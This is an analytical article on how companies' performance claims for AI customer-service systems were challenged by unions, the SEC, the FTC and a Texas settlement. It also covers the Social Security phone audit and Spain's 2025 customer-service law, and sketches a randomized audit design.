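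Some companies could produce randomized evidence themselves. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*, Jabarian says PSG now uses random assignment when it introduces its own AI. In Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, he complains that too many firms adopt AI first and then "retroactively try to prove its value through surveys or correlations".

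## Claims corrected from outside at Commonwealth Bank, Presto and Pieces Technologies

Most companies that use AI publish their figures without running such an experiment, and outsiders can seldom check them. But occasionally someone outside management has evidence against a claim and a reason to use it. This happened to Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, within weeks of a claim about its phone calls.

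### Commonwealth Bank's 2,000 calls

In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* explains that the bot finds out what callers want and passes them to a suitable specialist if needed. In late July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 of its customer service staff. Information Age's *CBA replaces 90 support staff with AI chatbot* reported that AI had diverted 2,000 calls a week from the contact centres and that the bank would then cut 45 text messaging jobs.

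Even if the bot did cut 2,000 calls a week, that was a weak argument for cutting 45 jobs. In Australia's standard 38-hour week, 45 full-time staff work 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each of those calls. If they spent only half their time on the phone, each call would still have had to last about 26 minutes, which is long for the "simple queries" the bank said the bot was automating. The bot may also have shortened other calls by sending people to the right specialist the first time, but the 2,000 figure would not include that saving.

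The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, said no company had told it of job cuts because of AI before, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. The union's members reported that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* calls the bank's claim of falling calls "an outright lie". The union says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank repeatedly refused to disclose call volumes. In August, with another hearing due on the 25th, the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts.

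#### What the bank conceded

A spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were therefore not redundant. The bank apologised to the staff and let them keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payment. Michael West Media's *Worker who lost job to chatbot confronts bank bosses* (2025) reports that the bank's chairman, Paul O'Malley, told one of the 45 "We made a mistake" at the annual meeting in October. In these statements the bank admitted misjudging how many people it needed, but it did not withdraw the figure of 2,000 or say that the bot had failed.

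The evidence that the bank also conceded a rise in calls is less direct. Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* attributes the concession to a report in the Australian Financial Review. The union says management admitted it hadn't properly considered that the rise would go on for months. If that is accurate, the bank knew calls were rising but expected them to fall back, which would be a forecasting mistake rather than a lie. Only the union accuses the bank of lying, and it had a reason to describe the job cuts harshly because it was fighting them.

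#### How calls can fall and rise at once

The bank and its staff may both have been right about the calls. Suppose a bank's staff answer 50,000 calls a week, averaging six minutes each. A bot then starts handling 2,000 three-minute calls a week on its own, while customers start calling 6% more often.

| Per week | Before the bot | After the bot | The same weeks without the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
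| Calls from customers | 50,000 | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| Calls the bot finishes | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Calls staff answer | 50,000 | 51,000 | 53,000 |
| Hours staff spend on calls | 5,000 | 5,200 | 5,300 |

These numbers are invented. A manager who compares the last two columns can truthfully say that the bot cut calls by 2,000, even though the first two columns show that staff are answering more calls than before. The bot saves 100 hours a week, which is less than three full-time jobs, and the bank needs more staff than it did before the launch. To decide on redundancies, the bank would need to forecast the total hours of work, which it can't do from the number of calls the bot handled.

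The bot may cause some of the rise in calls. If 500 of the 2,000 callers get a useless answer and ring again, the bank has avoided only 1,500 calls, but a counter attached to the bot will still show 2,000.

Staff were well placed to challenge this claim because it was about their own workload. They could see the overtime offers without access to the bank's call records, although they could show only that the phones were busy, not how many calls there had been. They would be much less useful for checking a satisfaction score for AI chats, since they see only the chats that reach them. The bank reversed its decision while the case was still before the tribunal, without an official finding on call volumes.

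Kathryn Sullivan, the employee O'Malley answered, had spent years writing scripts for the bank's chatbot and testing its replies. She told the meeting that some of the jobs offered back were not the ones people had lost. The bank has continued to expand its use of AI in customer service, and by July 2026 it was planning to extend an AI agent that connects customers to support beyond its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

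### Presto's "non-intervention" rate

The dispute at Commonwealth Bank was over call volumes and what they meant for jobs, while the one at Presto Automation, a Californian company, was over which human workers were counted. Presto sold Presto Voice, an AI system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, published its findings in a January order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

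Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed in five filings that Presto Voice eliminated "human order taking". It also told investors that the system had "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants and consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%.

The SEC found that the version Presto had built itself, which reached restaurants in September 2022, couldn't take an order alone. It worked in four steps:

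1. Software turned the driver's speech into text.
2. The text appeared on the screen of a worker elsewhere, often in the Philippines or India.
3. The worker entered the order into the restaurant's system.
4. Software turned the confirmation into speech and played it to the driver.

The workers entered every order. In June 2023, Presto began to pilot a more advanced version that could complete some orders itself, but workers still entered about 70% of orders.

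The "non-intervention" rate counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. Presto disclosed in December 2023 that the average rate for its own technology was 85%, and that only some restaurants reached 95%. At a typical restaurant, then, off-site workers entered every order, restaurant staff stepped in on about 15 of every 100, and the AI completed none alone. Even under Presto's own definition, its figure of more than 95% was higher than the average it later disclosed. Drivers who received the right order could not tell that someone abroad had typed it.

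A restaurant manager might still find the rate useful, because if off-site workers enter the orders reliably, the restaurant's own staff can cook and serve instead. But an investor wants to know what each order costs Presto, which was hiring, training and supervising the people who entered the orders. A customer service vendor's containment rate could mislead in a similar way if it counted only transfers to the client's staff while the vendor's own employees helped the AI.

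In October 2022 a Presto executive warned colleagues against using the term "automation rate" with customers because it wrongly implied that nobody was supervising the system. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was telling investors about 95% accuracy while the "AI is doing NONE of the work". According to the SEC, several other senior executives raised similar concerns. Yet from September 2022 to December 2024 the company had no established process for reviewing its periodic reports, and nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy.

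Presto's earlier figures came from another company, Hi Auto, whose technology ran every Presto Voice unit in commercial use until September 2022. Presto called the system "our technology" and published Hi Auto's order-completion rates without disclosing that it hadn't verified them itself. The SEC also found that Presto didn't understand how much human help the system needed, so it had no adequate basis for saying that the system eliminated human order taking. Businesses that repeat a vendor's resolution rate to their own investors may be taking a similar risk.

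#### A correction in instalments

Presto corrected its statements only after learning of the SEC's investigation. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* quotes the company's August 2023 claim that Presto Voice took more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention". In October the company disclosed that off-site workers entered and corrected orders. In November it said that more than 70% of orders needed their help. In December it explained that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version and that the share was 100% elsewhere, so the November correction had understated how much the business as a whole relied on these workers.

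US securities law makes it illegal to obtain money in a share sale by misstating an important fact or by leaving out one that investors need to avoid being misled by the other statements. The SEC has to prove only negligence, not intent to deceive. Even if Presto counted restaurant interventions correctly, it might have misled investors with the name it gave the result. An analyst who followed the company had taken "non-intervention" to mean that no human was involved and learned otherwise only from the November filing.

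The SEC ordered Presto not to break these rules again but imposed no monetary penalty, according to Perera (2025), in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*. The SEC said it had considered the company's financial condition and cooperation. Presto had raised about $55.5 million from investors when it went public in 2022 and another $9.5 million in May 2023. Nasdaq suspended trading in its shares in August 2024. That December, Presto sold its assets to a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital, which put in $18 million and kept the voice product going under the name Presto Phoenix, according to Mira (2025), in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*.

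### The Pieces settlement and its choice between disclosure and audit

The SEC sanctioned Presto for a misleading figure but didn't specify how it should present future ones. A Texas settlement did set such requirements for Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces doesn't deal with the kind of customers discussed so far, but the settlement's requirements could apply to any published performance figure.

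Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A hallucination is a statement an AI has made up. At least four large Texas hospitals used the product, and Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate applied to whole summaries, fewer than 54 in 5.4 million would have contained a critical hallucination.

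Such a low rate is very hard to verify. When checkers find no errors in a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the sample size, at 95% confidence. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would have to read 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no critical hallucinations. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of work for one clinician. A company could use software to check the summaries, but software that missed half the errors would halve the published rate.

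The number of affected summaries also depends on whether the error rate applies to statements or to whole summaries. If it applies to statements and a summary contains 20 of them, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means that about one summary in 5,000 has a critical hallucination, or more than 1,000 of the 5.4 million.

The Texas attorney general alleged that Pieces had misled hospitals about its accuracy, and announced a settlement with the company on 18 September 2024. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) and Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), the settlement requires Pieces to do one of two things when it advertises a metric for its AI. It can disclose what the metric means and how it calculated it, or it can have an independent auditor examine the product and confirm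 the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about the risks of its products and how far their staff should rely on them.

The agreement doesn't establish that the advertised rate was wrong. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains that the two sides filed it in court as an "Assurance of Voluntary Compliance" and that the state dropped its claims about the metrics in return. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its rate accurately. It paid no financial penalty, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. The agreement lasts five years, but the attorney general can end it after one if Pieces asks.

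Disclosing how a figure is counted is the cheaper option, but how much it helps depends on the figure. It would have solved most of the problem at Presto, because any investor would have understood "orders completed without help from restaurant staff, though our own workers enter them". It would have helped less at Commonwealth Bank, where readers needed to know the total number of calls as well as what "diverted" meant. Intercom already publishes its rule for counting resolutions, but buyers still can't tell how many of the customers who went silent were helped.

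The audit option is more demanding because someone outside the company has to find that the evidence supports the claim. But an auditor could still confirm an uninformative figure. Intercom's 76% might pass an audit that checked only whether the company had applied its rule correctly. To be useful, the audit would also have to test whether the rule measures what buyers think it measures.

### Air AI and the "entire job" of an agent

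The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has challenged a much bolder claim by Air AI, which sold small businesses an AI that makes and answers phone calls, along with business coaching and licences to resell the AI. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), filed that August, the company advertised that the AI could "do the entire job of a full time agent" with no training or management. In a marketing video, the company compared it with an "Average Rep" who takes holidays, burns out and costs $115,000 to replace, and said the AI would perform better than average from the start.

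The FTC alleged that the AI often couldn't place calls, book appointments, take down email addresses or answer questions accurately, and that buyers had to write an answer to every possible question beforehand. One buyer spent months building an agent to answer questions about a few house floor plans. The agent read out parts of the script that weren't meant for callers, hung up on people and made up answers. He never showed it to the building company he had hoped to sell it to.

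Air AI made only a general boast and, unlike Klarna, offered no satisfaction score or other measure comparing its AI with staff. Most of the FTC's case concerned promises about earnings and refunds, which had cost buyers about $19 million. The case is therefore a weaker guide than it first appears to how US law would treat an actual claim that AI performs as well as staff.

In March 2026 the FTC asked a federal court in Arizona to approve a settlement that all the defendants had signed. The FTC says the settlement would ban them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any goods or services. It includes an $18 million judgment, but the defendants can't afford that and would have to pay only $50,000, about a quarter of a cent for every dollar that buyers lost. They would also have to file compliance reports for 20 years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal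 Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026). The settlement takes effect only when a judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in May 2026.

### False claims and unhelpful ones

| Company | Claim | Who had contrary evidence | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | A bot took 2,000 calls a week, so 45 jobs were surplus | Staff, who were working overtime | Jobs restored, apology | None reported beyond voluntary exit payments |
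| Presto | More than 95% of orders needed no intervention | Its own executives | Corrected filings, SEC order | None |
| Pieces | Fewer than 0.001% critical hallucinations | Unclear, and Pieces stands by the rate | Five years of disclosure or audit | None |
| Air AI | Does a full-time agent's entire job | Buyers who tried it | Proposed settlement | $50,000 proposed |

Commonwealth Bank changed course much faster than Presto. It reversed its decision within a month, because staff noticed the problem at once and their jobs depended on it. Presto made its first misleading statements in November 2021 and corrected them in late 2023, and the SEC issued its order in January 2025. Investors had made their decisions long before. Presto had to put its corrections on the public record, whereas a union dispute can be settled by restoring the jobs, without anyone publishing a better figure.

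We can't estimate from four cases how often companies publish false figures, because these are only the ones that were exposed. The cases suggest that a false claim is most likely to be exposed when someone who can contradict it loses money or a job because of it. Few people have such a reason to challenge a satisfaction score that is slightly too high.

The law is also much better suited to false claims than to true but unhelpful ones. Information Age reports that AI agents at Optus, an Australian telecoms company, handled 2.2 million enquiries in a year, in under two minutes each. Those figures could be accurate without showing whether customers got what they needed. The same article reports that waiting times at Commonwealth Bank's call centres fell by 40% in the year after the bank added AI messaging to its app. The staff's experience doesn't necessarily contradict this, but other changes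 that year could have shortened the queues.

A regulator could argue that such a figure misleads by omission, as Presto's did. But US securities law requires companies to disclose only the facts that keep their statements from misleading investors, not everything a reader would need to judge the service. If Klarna's two satisfaction scores were nearly equal, "on par" was true, and the SEC would have to show that leaving out the response rates or the case mix made it misleading. That would be harder to prove than in Presto's case, where workers entered the orders that investors thought the AI was taking.

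Enforcement may also encourage vagueness. A published rate with a definition is much easier for critics to test than a claim that an AI is "world-class", and US courts often treat such boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable buyer relies on. A careful lawyer might therefore advise a company to drop the number instead of explaining it. The Texas terms have the same weakness, since they apply to metrics that Pieces chooses to advertise.

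These routes also work only if someone already has evidence against the company's claim. Presto's messages and Commonwealth Bank's call logs existed before anyone asked for them, and a formal audit, such as the one of the US Social Security telephone line, can examine records like these without waiting for a complaint. But no record shows how customers who ignored a survey would have answered it, so an investigator could get every document the company holds and still not know whether the published score was right.

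## The audit of the US Social Security telephone line

The US Social Security Administration pays retirement and disability benefits and takes questions about them on a national 800 number. It publishes call-centre figures much like a company's, and in 2025 it was sending a large share of its calls to automation. Its inspector general's office investigates the agency and reports to Congress. That year the office obtained the call records and recalculated the published figures, a check that company claims rarely get.

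The audit began with a dispute about waiting times. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) reported that its staff waited nearly an hour and 45 minutes on average when they called the line in June 2025. Later that summer the Social Security Administration was reporting waits of eight minutes. Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Frank Bisignano, the agency's commissioner, agreed that the inspector general should look into it. In July she asked how long callers waited, how the agency calculated its figures, and whether the information it gave the public was "accurate and complete".

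### What the auditors checked

The SSA Office of the Inspector General published its audit, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics*, on 22 December 2025. The auditors tested the formulas behind the agency's figures and recalculated the monthly results, using call data for the fiscal year from October 2024 to September 2025. They also compared the totals on the agency's website with those in its phone system. They concluded that the published figures were accurate and that the service had improved. Employees or automation had served 68 million callers, 65% more than in the previous year.

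Nobody outside Klarna has been able to check its satisfaction scores this way. The Social Security auditors, however, checked only calls to the national number, not calls made directly to the agency's 1,231 local field offices. They also didn't check the previous year's figures, which came from a different phone system, so the 65% is a comparison of a year they had checked with one they hadn't.

### Seven minutes or fifty

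The agency's main published figure is the "average speed of answer", which fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 minutes in September. The agency describes it as the average time callers actively wait on hold before they speak to an employee. When the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the phone system offers to call people back. Those who accept the first offer count as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

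The audit report also contains the waits that this figure leaves out. The last row of the table is an estimate that combines them.

| Average wait, in minutes | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published average speed of answer | 30 | 7 |
| Callers who stayed on the line until someone answered | 100 | 19 |
| Callers who waited for a callback | 152 | 62 |
| Everyone who reached an employee (estimate) | about 137 | about 50 |

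Of the 33.1 million callers who reached an employee over the year, 9.3 million (28%) stayed on the line and 23.8 million (72%) got a callback. September's waits were 19 minutes on the line and 62 minutes for a callback, which average about 50 minutes when weighted by these shares.

This estimate is approximate because the shares in September may have differed from those for the whole year. As a check, the published average should roughly equal the hold time multiplied by the share of callers who stayed on hold. For September, 7 ÷ 19 implies that about 37% of callers held, which lowers the estimate to 46 minutes. By either calculation, people who reached an employee had waited six or seven times as long as the published figure.

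The 7-minute figure may be a fair measure of how long the average caller had to stay on the phone, and a callback is much less unpleasant than an hour on hold. But callers also want to know when they will speak to someone. The agency doesn't record the estimated wait it gives people who accept a callback, so nobody can check whether those estimates were accurate. It also has no figures for the median wait, so we can't tell whether most callbacks took about an hour or a minority took half the day.

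Between January and September, the published average wait fell by 76% and the estimated average time to reach an employee fell by 64%. But the two could easily move in opposite directions. If waits stayed at September's 19 minutes for callers who held and 62 minutes for those who took a callback, but the share taking a callback rose from 63% to 80%, the published average would fall from 7 minutes to 4. The average time to reach an employee would rise from 46 minutes to 53.

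In March 2025 the agency's website gave the average hold time and the average wait for a callback, and from April it also showed live waits, updated every two minutes. In July the agency removed all of these figures but kept the average speed of answer, the number of callers served, the share handled by automation and a breakdown of how quickly it answered. Agency staff told the auditors that the changes reflected the views of its leaders. The agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year.

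Bisignano also told lawmakers that the agency changed the figures to avoid discouraging people from calling, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. Some people might give up on a benefit if they expected to wait two hours. But someone who trusts the 7-minute figure and calls during a lunch break may have to go back to work without an answer.

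### The calls that ended without service

The auditors found that about 25 million of 94 million calls ended without the caller getting any service. None of the averages above include the waits on these calls. Some people hung up while they were on hold, and others got a message that all the lines were full, which happened to 29% of callers trying to reach an employee in March. Some didn't answer any of the agency's three attempts to call them back. The agency also cancels any callbacks it hasn't made by the end of the day.

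Leaving out callers who gave up probably makes average waits look shorter. In September, callers who abandoned the queue had waited 22 minutes on average, compared with 19 minutes for those who stayed until someone answered.

By the agency's figures, roughly 58% of attempts to reach an employee succeeded over the year. Employees handled 33.1 million calls, while 21.3 million ended in the queue and about 3 million met a busy message. The figures count calls rather than people, so someone who got through on the fifth try would count as four failures and one success. The number of people who never got help must be much smaller than the number of failed calls, but nobody knows how small. Callers abandoned 911,000 calls in the queue in September, down from 3.4 million in January.

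### What automation did

Automation handled 35 million calls over the year, slightly more than employees did. The system uses recorded menus and a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. The auditors report that automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000 a month the previous year.

Both of those numbers are doubtful. Until April 2025 the agency counted automated responses instead of calls, so a person who asked about a replacement card and then about the location of a field office counted twice. The auditors consider the count accurate only from May. Based on a table that the Social Security Administration prepared for a 2026 letter to Senator Susan Collins, automation handled about 3.5 million calls a month up to April and about 2 million a month after that. Total calls to the line fell by only about 17%, so much of the drop in automated calls probably came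 from the new counting method.

In the same table, self-service accounts for 6.7 million calls in the first seven months of the previous year, or nearly a million a month. That is about three times the auditors' figure of 300,000 a month, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of automation. By the agency's later numbers, automation roughly doubled instead of growing tenfold. The count of 68 million callers served includes the automated calls, so the 65% increase may also be too high.

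An automated call counts as served if the system gave a response and the caller didn't go on to an employee. This is in effect a containment rate, so callers who got a wrong answer and hung up count as served.

In a survey after the call, 87% of those who answered the question said their issue was resolved on the first contact. But only people who have spoken to an employee can take that survey, so the 87% excludes callers who dealt only with the automated system, about half of everyone the agency served. The agency collects feedback on automation through a website form that covers all its services together. The audit report gives no response rate for the survey, so the 87% may also be skewed by non-response bias, like Samsung's chat ratings.

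The timing suggests that reassigned staff rather than software produced much of the improvement late in the year. The number of employees available for the national line fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 by June. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office workers to the line each day, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 within a month.

Those workers don't do their field office jobs on the days when they answer the national line. The auditors didn't examine what happened to that work, but the table for Senator Collins gives some indication. Between October 2025 and April 2026, employees on the national line served 5.4 million more callers than in the same months a year earlier, while field office employees served 3.6 million fewer callers by phone. Some people may have called the national number instead of a field office, but an audit of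 the national line alone would still credit the agency with all 5.4 million.

### The measure that disappeared from the draft

In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that an unpublished draft of the audit had also included "total wait time", a measure of how long callers took overall to reach an employee. *You Can't Trust Social Security's IG* (2026), a blog post, quotes the article at length. According to the draft, total wait time in 2025 averaged between 46 minutes and over two hours. The draft's revision history showed that this passage was removed after the agency had reviewed the draft.

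The estimates above come to 46–50 minutes for September and about 137 minutes for January, which fits the range in the draft. The deleted measure was therefore probably an average of the same kind, and readers can still roughly reconstruct it from the numbers in the final version. The auditors also kept a clear explanation that callbacks count as zero. But the public no longer has a single number to compare with the 7 minutes. That matters because few people read past an audit's summary, and this one gives the 7 minutes but not the 19 or the 62.

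The quoted passages show that the agency reviewed the draft and that the measure was then deleted, but not who asked for the change or why. The New Republic's *Trump Team Changed a Report to Hide How Bad DOGE Made Things* nevertheless attributes the deletion to the administration. Social Security Works' *Trump is Illegally Undermining Oversight of His Social Security Sabotage* (2026), a statement from a group that campaigns for larger benefits, calls it "a clear violation" of the inspector general's independence. Auditors normally let an agency comment on a draft because it may spot mistakes. If the auditors had found a mistake in this measure, however, they could have corrected it or explained why they were dropping it.

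Other details in the Post's account add to the doubts. President Trump had fired the agency's inspector general early in his second term, along with those at other agencies, and Michelle Anderson was running the office in an acting role. Two people familiar with her meetings with Bisignano told the Post that she met him regularly, gave him information about her work and wanted to keep a good relationship. In a recording, Bisignano told staff he thought the inspector general had wasted taxpayers' money by looking into the statistics, although he had agreed to the review and his agency had celebrated its result.

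The law requires inspectors general to tell Congress about any attempt by the agency to interfere with their independence. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers the six months to the end of March, lists "N/A" under that heading. It also repeats that callbacks count as zero. The "N/A" is a formal denial of interference, but the entry would be the same if the auditors had willingly removed the measure to avoid a quarrel. Rules on auditor independence matter because whether auditors can risk such a quarrel depends partly on who can dismiss them.

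### The agency's answer

The Social Security Administration presented the audit as a vindication in a press release issued the same day, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). In it, the agency said the "average wait time" fell from 30 minutes to 7 between January and September. The auditors had called those figures the "average speed of answer" and explained what that measure left out. Warren told Nextgov that Bisignano had lied about waiting times. The figures were real, so the stronger complaint is that he and the agency used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably.

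Bisignano defended the method at a congressional hearing in June 2026, where Representative Judy Chu, a California Democrat, called his statistics "extremely misleading", according to News From The States. He confirmed that callers who choose a callback count as waiting zero minutes, but disputed the auditors' callback times and said callbacks generally came in under 30 minutes (401k Specialist, *Social Security’s Bisignano Reports ‘Record Low’ Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*). "We measure it the same way every industry does," he said, according to Representative John Larson's office.

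He may be right about the industry, since average speed of answer is a standard call-centre figure that managers can use to judge whether they have enough people on the phones. That doesn't make it a good answer for people who want to know how long it will take to reach someone.

Callback times may well have improved since the audit. The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* (2026) reports that Bisignano claimed an average wait of under five minutes for May 2026. If callbacks took 30 minutes and seven in ten callers still chose one, the average time to reach an employee would be about 5 + 0.7 × 30, or 26 minutes. That would be much shorter than 50 minutes, but still five times the figure he gave. The table for Senator Collins, which runs to April 2026, has no callback times that would show whether they have improved.

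The size of the claimed improvement also depends on the starting point. Bisignano measures his 89% reduction from the worst month, November 2023, when the average speed of answer was about 42 minutes. It fell to 12 minutes by September 2024, before the current administration took office, and then rose again. Government Executive's *In partisan letter, Bisignano shifts blame on 1-800 call times* (2025) reports that current and former officials accused him of taking credit for earlier improvements. The agency's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) uses a fairer starting point and gives an average of 5.6 minutes for the whole fiscal year, down from 28 minutes two years before. It also says that call routing and automated voice systems now handle 40% of calls.

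Some of the progress doesn't depend on how anyone defines a wait. Employees on the national line served 22.9 million callers between October 2025 and April 2026, 40% more than in the same months two years earlier. Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group, told The Daily Upside that such a dramatic recovery "strains credulity" after the staff cuts, but that she hoped she was wrong.

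### Accurate figures and relevant ones

An auditor can check a published figure in two ways. One is to apply the organisation's own definition to the raw data and see whether it gives the same number. The inspector general's office did this thoroughly and reproduced the 7-minute figure. The other is to check whether the definition matches what the public will take the number to mean. Callers want to know how long they will wait to speak to someone and how likely they are to get through, and they can't learn either from the average speed of answer for September 2025.

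Warren had asked whether the information was "accurate and complete". The auditors list completeness among the things they tested, but their stated objective and conclusion mention only accuracy. They published most of what a reader needs to judge completeness but did not say whether the information was complete. They also made no recommendations to the agency.

There is a reasonable case for this restraint. Managers and Congress are responsible for choosing what to measure, and an auditor who picks the measures may end up defending them. Callers also care about different things, and someone at home all day may not mind waiting two hours for a callback.

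But the auditors could have tested relevance without choosing a measure for the agency, by comparing its words with its formula. The agency reported an "average wait time" to the public, and its formula counted people who had waited an hour as having waited zero minutes. An auditor checking the statement "callers waited 7 minutes on average to speak to an employee" would have found it false.

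## Spain's customer-service law and what an audit of AI outcomes would require

Spain's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, the state gazette, 2025) now requires many private companies to hire an auditor every year to check their customer-service figures, even if nobody has complained. Its preamble says that many complaints would never have reached the consumer authorities if companies had run better customer service, and describes people who call repeatedly and get contradictory answers from staff without proper training.

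### Who has to comply, and when

The law covers companies of any size that supply water, gas or electricity, carry passengers, deliver post, or provide telecoms or financial services in Spain. It also covers any other company that sells mainly to consumers there if, in the previous financial year, the company or its group had at least 250 workers, turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. The law applies wherever the company is based and whether or not it outsources its customer service.

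Financial firms follow their own sector's rules and are exempt from the new requirements on satisfaction surveys, evaluation and audits, because lawmakers thought these requirements overlapped with existing controls. Klarna has a Swedish banking licence, so it would probably not need an audit under this law. Telecoms companies also follow their own rules first, which let them use automated answering as long as customers can eventually reach a person.

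The law came into force on 28 December 2025. Its binding provision gives companies twelve months to adapt, although the preamble mentions six. *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela* (2026), from the Spanish legal publisher El Derecho, also gives 28 December 2026 as the deadline. The first full year under the new rules will therefore be 2027. Companies must have their evaluation documents ready by the end of the following March, so the first full set of audits may not appear until early 2028.

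### Three minutes to reach a person

| What the customer does | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Calls | Answer 95% of calls, "on average", in under three minutes |
| Asks for a person, by phone or online | Meet 95% of requests, "on average", in under three minutes |
| Makes a complaint, reports a fault or asks a question | Resolve it within 15 working days |
| Disputes a bill or a wrongful charge | Respond within five days |
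| Reports that a basic service, such as electricity, has stopped | Respond within two hours with what it knows about the cause and the repair |

A company may use a chatbot but can't make it the only way to get help. The chatbot has to let customers ask for a person at any point in the conversation. Someone unhappy with the operator can ask for a supervisor, who must take over in the same conversation or, if that isn't possible within three minutes, call back the same working day. The company may not hang up on people because the queue is too long.

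The law is ambiguous because it combines the words "on average" with a percentage. Lawmakers probably meant that, over a whole year, companies must answer 95% of calls within three minutes. But a company could argue that it has to answer 95% of calls, with an average wait of under three minutes for those calls. Suppose 100 people call, 80 wait one minute, 15 wait 12 minutes and five never get through. The average wait for the 95 answered calls is about 2.7 minutes, so the company would comply under its own interpretation, although it answered only 80% of all calls within three minutes.

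Spain's law defines the end of a wait more clearly than the US Social Security figures do. A call counts as answered only once the customer can explain the problem and ask for a person. That request starts a new three-minute limit, which only a person replying in real time can meet, so a callback an hour later shouldn't count as a wait of zero. But an AI that picks up at once and listens ends the first wait, so companies can meet the standard for answering calls without hiring anyone.

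### What the Spanish audit would show

Each company must evaluate its service every year, publish a description of how the evaluation works, and keep the documents for at least five years. It must also hire an auditor accredited by Spain's national accreditation body and publish the audit. The auditor has access to all the people, places, equipment and data needed, within data-protection limits. Smaller suppliers of basic services may do this every two years if they can justify it. The company must prove that it complied. Breaches count as minor consumer offences unless there are aggravating circumstances.

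The auditor checks that the evaluation system exists, that the company uses it, and that the error in each measure is no more than 5% of the true value. That limit is too loose for comparing AI with staff. If each truly satisfied 80% of customers, the company could report 84% for one and 76% for the other and still be within the limit.

The law doesn't require companies to report results for AI and staff separately. If a shop's AI is worse than its staff but scores the same because it handles easier chats, the shop could publish one combined score that hides the difference.

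Nearly all the service levels are about speed. A resolution must address everything the customer raised and give reasons for a refusal, but the law doesn't require the auditor to check whether it was right. The AI that told a customer her refund was on its way would have met the 15-day deadline within a minute. The company must also give each complaint a reference number, which would help to link repeat contacts, but questions it answers on the spot don't need one. The law defines complaints by their content, so a late refund should count as a complaint whatever the company calls it. If software files it as a question, though, there would be no number to trace.

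The law's survey rules improve on common practice. A company may not ask for a rating before it has resolved the problem, so it can't survey customers who are still hoping for a solution. The survey system must also help identify why customers are dissatisfied, especially whether the cause was the product rather than the customer service. But the law doesn't set a minimum response rate or require companies to publish their response rates, and the company decides when a problem counts as resolved.

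### How an outcome audit would work

To support a claim that its AI does as well as its staff, the shop in the refund example would need an audit that starts before the AI or the staff handle any of the chats being compared.

The shop and the auditor first choose the main outcome, the non-inferiority margin, the length of the test and the time window for counting a repeat contact. T-Tech's figures showed how much the window matters. For refunds due within five working days, two weeks would be a sensible minimum. The shop gives the auditor a dated, written copy of this plan, and the final report lists any later changes. If the AI must pass on several outcomes, the test also needs a larger sample. With three unrelated outcomes and a 90% chance of passing each, an AI that is as good as the staff would pass all three 73% of the time.

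Software then assigns customers at random as they arrive, before they have contact with the AI or staff. Most go to the AI, and a small holdout group goes to staff. Customers who return in a new chat days later should stay in the same group. Those assigned to the AI can still ask for a person, as Spanish law requires, but their results count toward the AI's. Staff in the holdout need to get easy questions as well as hard ones.

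The log also has to start when the customer arrives. If the software creates a record only once a conversation starts, it misses people who left during the greeting or gave up in the queue. Each record needs the time, the assigned group, the channel, any handover and how the contact ended. The auditor can then check that finished, escalated and abandoned contacts add up to the number of arrivals, and compare that number with an outside count, such as the telephone company's call records. Phone, email and chat records need to share a customer number, or a customer who gives up on the chat and phones instead will look like a success.

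#### Outcomes that don't depend on a survey

Several records show what happened after the contact without asking the customer anything:

- repeat contacts about the same problem, through any channel
- complaints, including those to a regulator or to the customer's bank
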